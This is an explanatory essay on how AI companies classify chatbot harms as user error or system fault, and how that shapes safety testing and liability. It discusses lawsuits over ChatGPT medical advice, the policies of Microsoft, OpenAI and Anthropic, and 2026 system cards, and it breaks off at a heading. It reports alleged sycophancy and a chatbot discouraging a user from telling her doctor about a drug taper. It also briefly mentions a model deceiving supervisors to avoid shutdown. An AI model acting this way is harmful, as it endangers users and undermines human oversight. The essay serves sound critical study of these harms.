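# User error or system fault: how AI companies classify harms, and what that does to safety testing and liability

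## What it means to blame the user or the system for an AI harm

When someone is harmed by following an AI chatbot's bad advice, the harm has at least two causes, the system's advice and the person's decision to act on it. The companies that build chatbots, and the courts, regulators and researchers who deal with them, have to decide which cause to name. They can blame the user for trusting the chatbot too much, breaking its terms of use or mistaking it for something it isn't. Or they can blame the system for a false answer, flattery or a design that invites dependence. Both descriptions can be true of the same event, but the choice between them matters because each calls for a different safety test and a different fix, and perhaps for a different party to pay.

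### One death, several descriptions

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, took 400 milligrams of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine a day for epilepsy. In October 2026 her parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), they allege that GPT-4o, a model then available in ChatGPT, drew up a plan in January to reduce her dose to zero in about 25 days. Wan worried that the drug affected her speech and wanted to be more fluent in job interviews. Her parents also allege that ChatGPT advised her not to tell her doctor about the taper and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug's level. She died in February, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. No court has yet ruled on whether the taper contributed to her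 death.

One way to describe this is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output, or delegating to it, when the user would have done better not to. The Straits Times' headline *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) implies overreliance in this sense. Testing for it requires a human-subject evaluation, which measures what real people do with a system. Researchers would show volunteers a mix of sound and unsound dosing advice, with nobody taking real pills, and count how often they went along with the unsound advice. The result is an acceptance rate, the share of a system's wrong outputs that users act on.

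Another description is prohibited use, meaning use that breaks a company's terms or usage policy, whether or not the user means harm. OpenAI used this description in answering a lawsuit over advice about a diagnosed medical condition. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that the company told The New York Times that under its terms people should not use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment. In the same reply, OpenAI also described the system, saying that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care. Its spokesman called Wan's case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that she had used an older version that was no longer available. In another suit, covered in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him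 from seeking treatment for symptoms that came before a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. OpenAI's position there is that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, which concerns the role a user gives it.

The test for prohibited use is whether the model refuses the request and, if it doesn't, whether the company notices. But a company's rules can apply to its model as well as its users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* covers a suit over the overdose death of Sam Nelson. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs, but that an updated model then began coaching him. It also alleges that such personally tailored medical advice violated OpenAI's own rules. If that is right, it is odd to say the user was the one who broke the policy.

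A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, recounts that Wan asked ChatGPT about cutting her pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT approved and called this a common kind of "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told The New York Times that they had never heard the term.

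Researchers can test a model for hallucination without users by giving it medical questions and having doctors mark the answers. In *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) describe a large test without users, the NOHARM study. It ran chatbots through 100 clinical cases and judged their responses against a benchmark from a panel of 29 physicians. Depending on the model, between 8.9% and 24.5% of responses had the potential to cause severe harm. These percentages don't measure how many patients would have followed those responses.

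Even marking a chatbot's answers can be difficult. The US label for lamotrigine advises people who stop the drug to step down over at least two weeks, so a 25-day schedule does not look too fast, and someone checking only the pace might pass it. The parents object that a chatbot designed the withdrawal at all and, they allege, helped to keep the doctor out of it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports the claim that ChatGPT was "effectively practicing medicine without a license". That is a claim of system fault, meaning a cause of harm in the model, the interface or the company's design choices, and it could succeed even if every sentence about lamotrigine were accurate.

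The alleged praise for skipping the blood test also suggests sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025 and told ChatGPT that she saw it "as a friend". This raises the possibility of emotional reliance, which is dependence on a chatbot for emotional support to the point of harming the user's wellbeing or other relationships. A test made of single medical questions would miss both problems. Developers can test for them in long conversations with a simulated user, a model that plays the part of a person so that the test can run automatically.

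### What the user gets wrong

A user misperception is a false belief about how accurate an AI system is, what kind of thing it is, or what role it can safely fill. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces each of these to a different source. People misjudge accuracy when they mistake fluency for reliability, since models state errors in the same fluent, confident language as everything else. Human-like conversation, with follow-up questions and empathy, leads people to attribute more agency to a machine than it has. And because a chatbot will respond on nearly any subject, people may assume it is competent in all of them and use it as a doctor or a close friend.

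Someone can hold one of these beliefs without the others. A person may know that ChatGPT is software and makes mistakes, and still use it as a doctor because the next appointment is a month away. (Wan's remark about friendship is weak evidence that she was confused about what she was talking to, since people also use the word loosely.) A notice that the user is talking to a machine would correct a mistaken belief about what it is, but would not correct a wrong dose.

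Overreliance doesn't require a false belief either. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as a behaviour, distinct from trust, and note that people also rely on machines to save time or reduce their workload. Some of the causes they list belong to the user, such as limited attention and automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, links that tendency to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. But Ibrahim and colleagues also list sycophantic models, overconfident phrasing and interfaces that do nothing to slow users down. Overreliance is therefore something a user does, but a system fault may still be the reason for it, so a company that files a harm under overreliance has identified the final step that led to the harm without explaining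 why the user took it.

### Two meanings of "misuse"

The word "misuse" is confusing because two fields use it for nearly opposite things. In AI security it usually means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. In the older study of automation it means relying on a machine too much. Parasuraman and Riley defined it this way in 1997, along with three related terms. "Use" is voluntarily turning automation on or off. "Disuse" is neglecting it, commonly because false alarms have taught people to ignore it. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. They add that abuse can promote misuse, so a user's overreliance may be caused by the designer.

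Researchers in this tradition don't think people who misuse automation mean harm. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes misuse as inadvertent. One of its cases is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in.

The two senses call for different remedies. A company can refuse malicious requests and ban the accounts that send them. A ban would not solve overreliance, but the company can make answers more accurate, show uncertainty or send the person to a doctor. Foreseeable misuse falls between the two and means use the maker did not intend but should have expected. Medical questions are hard to call unexpected. EMARKETER reports that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or some 200 million people, send a health-related prompt each week.

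### Counting the harm

A simple piece of arithmetic shows why a test of the system and a test of the user can give different pictures of the same product:

harms = answers × error rate × acceptance rate × share of accepted errors that do harm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a million answers and 2% are wrong. Users accept half of the wrong answers, and 1% of those do harm. The company then improves the model until only 1% of answers are wrong, but users notice the improvement, check less, and accept 80% of the remaining errors.

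| | Before | After | After, with a quarter more use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Wrong answers | 20,000 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Harms | 100 | 80 | 100 |

A test that counted only errors would show a 50% improvement, while harm fell by 20%. If people also used the better model 25% more, total harm would not have fallen at all, even though the average answer would be safer.

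The formula is arithmetically exact because each share is a share of what the previous step left over, but changing one factor may change the others. Parasuraman and Riley list the reliability of automation among the things that affect how people monitor it, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to spot as systems grow more capable, because the outputs are more convincing. With volume and severity fixed, a lower error rate reduces harm only if acceptance rises by a smaller factor than the error rate falls. Halving the error rate can't increase harm if acceptance starts at 50%, since acceptance can at most double, but it could if acceptance starts at 20%. How much acceptance actually changes is an empirical question that testing the model alone can't answer.

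Acceptance is also hard to measure. The crudest measure is how often a person's final answer agrees with the machine's, but that includes people who would have given the same answer anyway. A better one is the "switch fraction", the share of people who give their own answer first and then change it to match the machine's. For numerical answers, "weight of advice" is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who guesses 100 milligrams, hears 200 and settles on 150 scores 0.5. All three measures work best with one piece of advice and one decision, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that chatbot conversations often have neither. Wan's case involved thousands of messages and a plan that ran for weeks, so it is unclear what would count as one piece of advice or one decision.

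The formula also leaves out right answers that people reject, since it counts only wrong answers that they accept. A frightening enough warning on every medical reply would lower the acceptance rate, but some of the people it put off would have been better off following the advice.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers an account of why people are so often blamed when automated systems fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had limited control over, and this protects the technology's reputation.

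At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. A similar sequence led to the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the crew, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet reached this aircraft.

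Elish's discussion of certification is the part of her account most useful for thinking about testing. Regulators certified the autopilot as software, and it counted as working correctly as long as it gave the pilot a specified time to take over. They did not certify the handover itself, where the trouble arose, so under the rules the pilot was the only component that could have malfunctioned.

Users are sometimes at fault. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, and that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way. Operators aren't always blamed, either. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators traced the error to software, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and months of inquiry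 had passed before the story broke.

Some critics take the idea of misplaced blame too far. Truthout's *Blaming Workers for AI Shortcomings* applies it to Microsoft, which blamed "human error" after a travel article on its website recommended the Ottawa food bank to tourists. The piece concedes that nobody outside can know what happened, then says it doesn't really matter whether human error was to blame. It does matter, because a charge of misplaced blame needs some idea of where the blame belongs.

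The analogy with chatbots is also imperfect. Pilots and plant operators are trained professionals, whereas a chatbot user usually has no training and is often the one who gets hurt. But a user typically has more time than a pilot in a stall, and can close the chat and ring a pharmacist. User fault therefore seems more plausible in some chatbot cases and less in others, which is a reason to examine them one at a time.

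### A hypothesis in three steps

Elish's autopilot example suggests that the scope of a test can settle in advance who is able to fail it. Applied to AI companies, the idea becomes a hypothesis with three steps:

1. The way a company describes a harm affects whether and how it tests for that harm.
2. What the company tests affects what it pays to fix.
3. The descriptions and the test results together affect who is liable when someone gets hurt.

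The link between how a company describes a harm and how it tests for it is the easiest to check, because companies publish both the descriptions and the tests. Descriptions appear in usage policies and in responsible-AI standards, a company's internal rules for how its AI products must be assessed, built and released. Tests appear in system cards, the reports that companies publish with their models, which include first-party evaluations, tests that the maker itself runs or reports. If companies tested harms they blame on users as thoroughly as harms they blame on the model, that would be evidence against the link. So would finding that cost explained the pattern equally well. Recruiting volunteers is more expensive than marking a model's answers and takes longer to repeat, so a company might skip human-subject evaluations however it described the harm. Regulation, reputation and the severity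 of the harm could also explain the pattern. The most telling evidence would come from a harm whose description changed while these other factors stayed the same.

Spending is harder to trace because companies seldom publish safety budgets broken down by harm. Testing would seem to have little influence on funding if companies spent in response to headlines and lawsuits and ran tests afterwards to justify the spending, or if they measured a problem for years without paying to fix it.

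The link to liability would fail if courts divided the blame without regard to a company's categories or test results, including under comparative fault, a rule that divides damages by each party's share of the blame. The influence might even run the other way, with fear of liability shaping how a company frames harms. A thorough test might hurt the company that ran it by proving that it knew of the danger, and lawyers who foresee this could shape both the policy's wording and the choice of tests. The published documents could then look much the same as if the hypothesis were true.

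## How company standards and policies assign responsibility

An AI company typically writes a responsible-AI standard for its engineers, and terms of use and a usage policy for its customers. The customer documents set out how customers may use the product and limit what they can claim if it fails. The company may attribute the same harm to the system in one document and to the user in another, so anyone quoting a company's position needs to check who the passage was written for.

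### Microsoft's 2022 standard

Microsoft (2022) published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, which sets out rules for its engineers as a list of goals, each with numbered requirements. Two goals deal with automation bias. Goal A5, on human oversight, covers all the company's AI systems. Goal T1, on making systems intelligible, covers those intended to inform decisions by or about people.

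Under both goals, product teams must help people to "remain aware of the possible tendency of over-relying on outputs". On its own, this requirement attributes the problem to the user, who has the tendency. But T1 also requires the team to document "how the system design discourages automation bias", which implies that a product can strengthen or weaken the tendency.

Both goals also require teams to evaluate how well people can use the system. Under A5, the team must test a near-release version to check whether the people overseeing the system can carry out their tasks, such as overriding it, "in realistic conditions of system use". Under T1, it must check whether people who act on the system's outputs, or are affected by the resulting decisions, can interpret those outputs "reasonably well". Microsoft recommends that user researchers design these evaluations. So a company can describe overreliance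 as a human tendency and still require its teams to test how people use the system as well as the system itself.

These evaluations establish only whether a person can override the system and read its output, but overreliance depends on whether the person actually does so. A radiologist might show that she knows how to reject a suggestion and what a confidence score means, yet still accept most of the wrong suggestions when she is busy. A team that measured the acceptance rate would catch this, but Microsoft lets teams choose their own metric. The clause on discouraging automation bias calls for a description of the design, but not for a measurement of whether the design works.

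Responsibility can also pass to someone outside the company. A5 lets Microsoft give "guidance" to a third party when Microsoft does not control the interface or the oversight that needs evaluating. This is reasonable up to a point, because Microsoft can't redesign a hospital's screen. But a hospital that buys a model through a cloud platform may have no user researchers, and the clause doesn't require Microsoft to check whether anyone ran the evaluation.

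The fairness goal F1 is stricter. It applies where demographic groups might get a different quality of service that Microsoft "can remedy by building the system differently", a condition that already treats the system as the thing to fix. For each metric, the team must document any target minimum performance level for all groups and a target maximum gap between them. Suppose a team wants its speech recogniser to get at least 95% of words right for every group, with a gap of no more than two percentage points. If the recogniser gets 97% right for one group and 92% for another, it misses both targets. The team must then reconsider the design, including the training data and the algorithm, and tell customers about any remaining shortfall.

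Microsoft's reliability goals require teams to set a number for the acceptable error rate. Teams must also define release criteria for A5 and T1, but these need not include a maximum for the harm formula's acceptance rate, which is the rate at which people accept wrong outputs. A team that misses the A5 or T1 criteria can consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap.

The framing hypothesis predicts this pattern, but goal F3 in the same document counts against the hypothesis. F3 concerns outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups of people. Microsoft locates this harm in the system's outputs, yet F3 contains no numerical targets or release criteria, which makes it looser than the two goals on automation bias. In a note on mitigation, Microsoft acknowledges that the methods for dealing with such outputs are less advanced than those for unequal service. The lack of a way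 to measure a harm may therefore explain a loose requirement just as well as blame does. Word accuracy is easy to compare across groups, but it is harder to decide what counts as demeaning or how much reliance is too much.

The list of intended uses also lets the company shift responsibility to users. If monitoring turns up a new use that a system can't serve reliably, the team must list it as unsupported in the customer documentation. Customers should be told this, but it means the next person harmed by that use will have gone outside the documented limits, even though the product hasn't changed. Since the company knew about the use when it wrote the warning, "foreseeable misuse" would be a fairer description than "user error".

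### Testing for overreliance

Microsoft has since given its teams more help with the part of the test that the Standard left open. Its *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* (Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil, 2025) is for products whose answers draw on a reliable source, such as a database or web search. It defines overreliance as users accepting incorrect or incomplete outputs, "typically because AI system design makes it difficult to spot errors".

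To assess the risk, a product team first has to work out what kinds of mistakes the AI can make, how often it makes them and how hard they are to notice. Accuracy alone doesn't determine the risk, because frequent mistakes reach more users but rare ones may be harder to detect. The team then considers what would happen if users accepted the mistakes, and which users would be most likely to. People who know little about AI or the subject are at higher risk, as are people doing an unfamiliar task and those who already trust AI highly. Teams are also encouraged to imagine the news headline that would follow. The sample headline, "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data", mentions both the company's reliance and the product's fault.

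The team then designs for three goals:

- **Realistic mental models.** Users should understand what the system can do, roughly how it works and what mistakes to expect. User researchers might check whether people realise that the system generates text and does not merely retrieve it.
- **Signals to verify.** The interface should show users when an answer needs checking, for instance by highlighting uncertain words or adding a confirmation step. Researchers check whether this gets people to review and edit the output before using it.
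- **Easier verification.** Sources and explanations should reduce the effort of checking. Researchers check whether people can find them and whether they help, using measures such as task accuracy and time on task.

Task accuracy is the closest measure to an acceptance rate, because when a test includes wrong answers, people who accept them will get the task wrong. Passi and colleagues consider this kind of evidence essential because many remedies can backfire. Even incorrect explanations can increase trust, and people can trust an answer more merely because it includes sources.

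Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, part of its guidance for interface designers, describes overreliance as "a design-level harm as much as a model-level one". Reviewers score each product from 0 to 3 on how well it prevents overreliance, and a product that scores 0 or 1 fails regardless of its other scores.

A product can avoid that severe penalty without any evidence about users. Under the rubric in Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, another page of the guidance, a product earns a 2 if most AI outputs carry a disclaimer, the interface generally includes sources and users can check the information. The team doesn't have to show that fewer people accept wrong answers, and it could gain marks for adding source links even if they make users more trusting. Microsoft explicitly blames the design here, but at this stage it only requires an inspection of the interface. The speed of checking a screen against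 a list seems to explain this better than framing does.

### What the 2026 version changed

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a rebuilt Standard. Its Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft makes, and a new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft makes available to its staff or the public. Core requirements apply to every model, platform and application, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks).

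Microsoft's Deployer Chapter requires teams to evaluate "reasonably foreseeable misuse" along with intended uses, and to put in safeguards "discouraging inappropriate reliance", so the company takes on duties even when it didn't build the AI. When customers build on Microsoft's own technology, the company uses the term "shared responsibility". Between January and the report's publication in September, it issued 20 application and platform cards, which explain its role in developing the technology and the steps customers can take to use it safely.

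The larger change concerns emotional reliance. In 2022 Microsoft's main rule about human-like systems was goal T3, which required teams to tell people they were dealing with an AI unless this was obvious. That does little for users who know the chatbot is software and grow attached anyway. The new Sensitive Interactions Policy, for chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users, also requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour. It sets boundaries to help users "avoid emotional entanglement", with stronger safeguards for young people.

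The Microsoft team behind Copilot Health, a service released to some US adults in May 2026, made a similar choice about medical questions. The team noticed that users often leave out important details. For example, someone asking about calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight. Even a factually correct answer to an incomplete question may be useless. The team treated such omissions as a risk in the product rather than the user's mistake, and designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions.

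Before release, the team ran automated tests, and more than 250 clinicians and some members of the public assessed the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and overall safety. Microsoft's account of the case doesn't include an acceptance rate.

### What companies tell their customers

Microsoft's lawyers have taken a different position from its designers. According to *The AI and Copilot Risks Your Organization Needs to Understand*, an article by the security firm HALOCK, Microsoft's October 2025 terms for Copilot described it as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. Seven months later, Microsoft was offering a Copilot for health questions to some members of the public.

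OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are more detailed. Users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of facts or use it in place of professional advice. They must evaluate its accuracy before using it, with human review "as appropriate", and accept that they use it at their "sole risk". OpenAI caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for all use of the outputs and for evaluating their accuracy.

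OpenAI's terms attribute inaccurate output to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning" rather than to user error, but they make users responsible for catching it. Another clause forbids using output about a person for any purpose with a legal or material impact on them, such as a medical decision. Taken literally, this would cover a patient's decision about their own medication, although most of the examples, such as credit and employment, suggest it is aimed at decisions about other people.

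OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are friendlier in tone. OpenAI writes that it assumes "the very best of our users" and calls responsible use "a shared priority". A change in the policies also matters for medical cases. The October 2025 version, as quoted by the legal website Practice Source, restricted "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without a licensed professional's involvement. The current rule is aimed at people "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. Someone who asks ChatGPT about her own prescription is not offering anyone a tool, so it would be harder to say she had broken this rule. She would still breach the terms of use if she treated the answer as a substitute for a doctor's. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions clarified "requirements for high-stakes uses"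 but does not explain why the wording on licensed advice changed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classifies advice on starting, stopping or adjusting a medication as a high-risk recommendation in its *Usage Policy*. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" such a recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and remains responsible for its accuracy. The person receiving it must also be told that AI produced it. A clinic that builds an app on Claude could follow these rules. They are harder to apply when someone types a question at home, because the same person asks for the advice, receives it and would have to find a reviewer.

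None of these clauses requires the company to test anything. Contract terms exist to allocate risk and can support a defence in court, so they are weak evidence of what the engineers believe or measure. A company might disclaim all reliance in its terms and still run excellent studies of how users rely on its product.

### Where manipulation fits

AI companies have separate policies, called frontier safety frameworks, for the most severe risks from their most capable models. These largely sort the risks into misuse, where a person uses a model to cause harm, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Harm that results when an ordinary person trusts a chatbot too much doesn't obviously fit either category.

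Microsoft's version, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers capabilities that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Microsoft updated it in early 2026 to clarify how it tracks "harmful manipulation and loss of control". The word "manipulation" could cover several kinds of events. A fraudster might use a model to write messages that persuade pensioners to hand over their savings, which is misuse. A model might deceive the people supervising it to avoid being shut down, which is misalignment. Or a chatbot might keep a lonely person talking for hours because its training rewarded replies that people liked, though nobody planned that result.

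Usage policies cover the fraudster. OpenAI forbids customers to use its services to "manipulate or deceive people" or to exploit their vulnerabilities, and Anthropic forbids products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to impair people's decisions. These rules bind customers, so they do little for a customer whom the company's own chatbot has manipulated. Among Microsoft's policies, the Sensitive Interactions Policy comes closest to covering the lonely user.

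The tests for these cases differ too. An evaluator can measure whether a model writes persuasive scam messages by trying them on volunteers, but would learn almost nothing from this about how three months of flattering conversation with the model affects a user's friendships. A company that had tested for only one of these problems could still honestly report that it had tested for manipulation.

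### Belief in a conscious machine

Some users come to believe that a chatbot is conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued in a 2025 essay that this consciousness is an illusion, and asked designers to avoid creating that illusion. On this view, designers are responsible for preventing a mistake that users make.

Microsoft similarly forbids its designers to suggest that the AI has "emotions, consciousness, or social bonds". A product scores 0 for voice and tone if its AI frequently uses phrases such as "I feel" or "I think", and 3 if it consistently avoids emotional language. Reviewers again inspect the product's wording and don't have to ask users what they believe.

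Anthropic treats the welfare of its models as an open question. Its usage policy forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", which presents the user as someone who might wrong the model. The rule doesn't commit Anthropic to the view that Claude can suffer, because a company could adopt it as a precaution. But it does make a user's belief harder to classify as a misperception, which has to be false. If the question is open, a user who thinks Claude *might* be conscious isn't mistaken, while one who is certain either way is overconfident. A survey would need to ask how confident users are, because "yes" or "no" answers alone couldn't distinguish these groups.

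Much of the practical harm can be tested without settling whether chatbots are conscious. A person who stops seeing friends to talk to a chatbot has lost something either way.

### How much to ask of users

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the company wanted to "give adult users a lot of freedom" and to "trust them to be responsible with the tool". *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) quotes this to criticise it, but there are reasons for relying on users beyond corporate convenience.

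One argument for leaving responsibility with users is that adults should be free to make risky decisions about their health and money, as they do all the time. A chatbot that refused every serious question would treat careful people as careless and give less help to people who can't easily see a doctor. Users also know things the company may not, such as what other drugs they take, whether they have a doctor and whether the question is for a novel. A security specialist at Microsoft argues that misjudging when to trust AI is the most common way people come to harm from it. If that is right, teaching people when to trust it could prevent harm that better models would not.

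Maitra and colleagues reply that companies make it hard for users not to trust chatbots, then ask them not to. Chatbots give false answers in a confident tone, and OpenAI responds with a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. They argue that this "subtly shifts the verification burden onto users". They make the same complaint about companion apps. Character.ai reminds its users that the AI is not a real person, and Replika warns that its AI is not equipped to give advice. They ask why teenagers can use these apps freely if the apps are misleading enough to need such warnings.

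The argument from warnings is too broad if it applies to every product, since ladders and painkillers also carry warnings. It is stronger when the warning contradicts the rest of the product, as when an app built for intimacy carries a warning not to take it seriously.

Maitra and colleagues also claim that talk of personal responsibility crowds out collective remedies, because public attention is limited. Their evidence comes from research on climate change and may not apply inside a company. Microsoft's Standard, for example, calls for both user awareness and better design in the same clause. Maitra and colleagues don't absolve users, and they accept that courts have rightly penalised lawyers for citing cases that an AI invented.

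The lawyers' example suggests that the disagreement depends on whether the user can check the output. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute and has a professional duty to do so, but a patient asking how fast to come off a drug usually doesn't know enough to judge the answer. OpenAI's terms give both the same duty to evaluate the output. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), an earlier Microsoft review of about 60 papers, notes that calls for human oversight make users "the last line of defense against AI failures", and that overreliance makes it hard for them to do that job.

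The patient could still check the answer with a doctor or pharmacist, as the terms tell her to. That is fair to ask if the product doesn't discourage it. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT advised their daughter not to tell her doctor about the taper. If they are right, the system undermined the one check that would have made it reasonable to leave the responsibility with her.

The table sets out how the companies' documents treat the main harms.

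| Harm and document | Named cause | Party told to act | Test required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse service for some groups (Microsoft, goal F1) | How the team built the system | Product team | Performance by group, against any minimum level and a maximum gap |
| Unreliable output (Microsoft, reliability goals) | System errors and operating conditions | Product team | Error rate against a documented limit |
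| Automation bias (Microsoft, goals A5 and T1) | A human tendency that design can discourage | Product team, or a third party with guidance | Whether people can oversee the system and interpret its output |
| Overreliance (Microsoft, 2025 framework) | Design that makes errors hard to spot | Product team | User research, including task accuracy |
| Overreliance (Microsoft, design rubric) | Missing disclaimers, sources or means of checking | Interface designers | Inspection of the interface, scored 0 to 3 |
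| Emotional entanglement (Microsoft, Sensitive Interactions Policy) | Human-like behaviour in open-ended conversation | Product team | Risk evaluation, method not specified |
| Belief that the AI is conscious (Microsoft, design rubric) | Wording that suggests feelings or social bonds | Interface designers | Inspection of the wording, scored 0 to 3 |
| Acting on false output (OpenAI, terms of use) | Probabilistic technology, plus reliance without checking | User | None for the company; the user checks each output |
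| Bad medical advice (Anthropic, usage policy) | Advice delivered without qualified review | Customer and a qualified reviewer | None for the company; the reviewer checks each recommendation |
| Manipulating other people (OpenAI and Anthropic, usage policies) | A customer's conduct or product | Customer | None; the companies monitor use and can suspend accounts |

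## What the 2026 system cards measure

System cards show which of these harms a company tests for before it releases a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers most of the problems in Bowen Wan's case, including false statements, poor health advice and emotional reliance. Its tests for these harms score what the model writes or does, and none of them reports an acceptance rate.

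### False statements that users noticed

To test Astra for hallucination, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It removed identifying details, then measured how often Astra's replies contained any factual error and how often they repeated the reported one. Suppose a user had reported that the earlier model invented a side effect of a drug. If Astra's reply left out that side effect but gave the wrong maximum dose, it would count as an error on the first measure but not on the second.

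Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones. The gap was widest when the models had very little time to reason.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to error, so the rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. Relying on user reports matters even more for measuring overreliance, because people report the errors they notice, while overreliance involves errors they miss. Someone who believes a wrong dose has no reason to report it unless she later learns it was wrong. Counting every error in the new reply helps, because a grader can find mistakes the user overlooked, but the test still overrepresents topics on which users knew enough to catch an error.

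The test probably also favours new models a little. A conversation enters the set because an older model failed in it, so a newer model would probably repeat fewer of those errors even if it made just as many elsewhere. If some of the reports concerned Sol, part of Astra's lead could come from this. Real users' reports determined which conversations OpenAI used, but neither measure covers what those users did with the false answers.

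### Conversations with simulated users

OpenAI tests for problems with mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm by using simulated users that push the model towards a bad reply. Each simulated user message depends on the model's previous reply, so the conversation can go in unscripted directions. A fixed transcript can't adapt in this way, so if it already has the chatbot telling the user to ring her sister, the test can't show whether the new model would have encouraged her to confide only in the chatbot.

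OpenAI then checks every reply against its policies and reports the share that comply. Astra did better than Sol in all three areas. Under OpenAI's rule on emotional reliance, which covers users of any age, the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". The test therefore measures the model's behavior, even though "emotional reliance" describes a person's condition.

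A score based on single replies can make a model look safer than it is over a whole conversation. If 99% of replies comply and each conversation has 50 replies, about 40% of conversations will contain at least one violation, assuming that violations are independent. In practice violations probably cluster, so fewer conversations would contain any, but those that did would contain more of them.

Transluce, an independent evaluator, published a large test of this kind in August 2026. The test simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models, and covered 14 behaviours. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing and role-play about suicide. To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about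 how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude for mental-health support.

Even so, the simulations produced a little over a million messages, or about 20 per conversation. Wan averaged about ten times that many messages a day. An attachment that takes months to form may not appear in 20 messages, however realistic they are.

A simulated user also can't act on advice by cutting off friends or taking pills. It might write that it will skip a blood test, but that depends on the underlying model's instructions and training. Researchers could use such decisions to estimate an acceptance rate only if they had first shown that simulated users follow advice about as often as real people do.

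For some harms, though, simulation may be the only ethical option, because testing replies on suicidal volunteers might make things worse for them. By contrast, volunteers could safely help test for overreliance on tax advice, as long as they didn't file the returns they prepared.

OpenAI's separate tests for users under 18 cover six categories, including emotional reliance. The company trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships. Astra improved on Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. ChatGPT also encourages teenagers to take a break during long sessions. The published scores measure only how well the model keeps to the teenage standards, not whether teenagers take those breaks. OpenAI could probably get that simple measure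 of human behaviour from usage records.

### Scoring health advice

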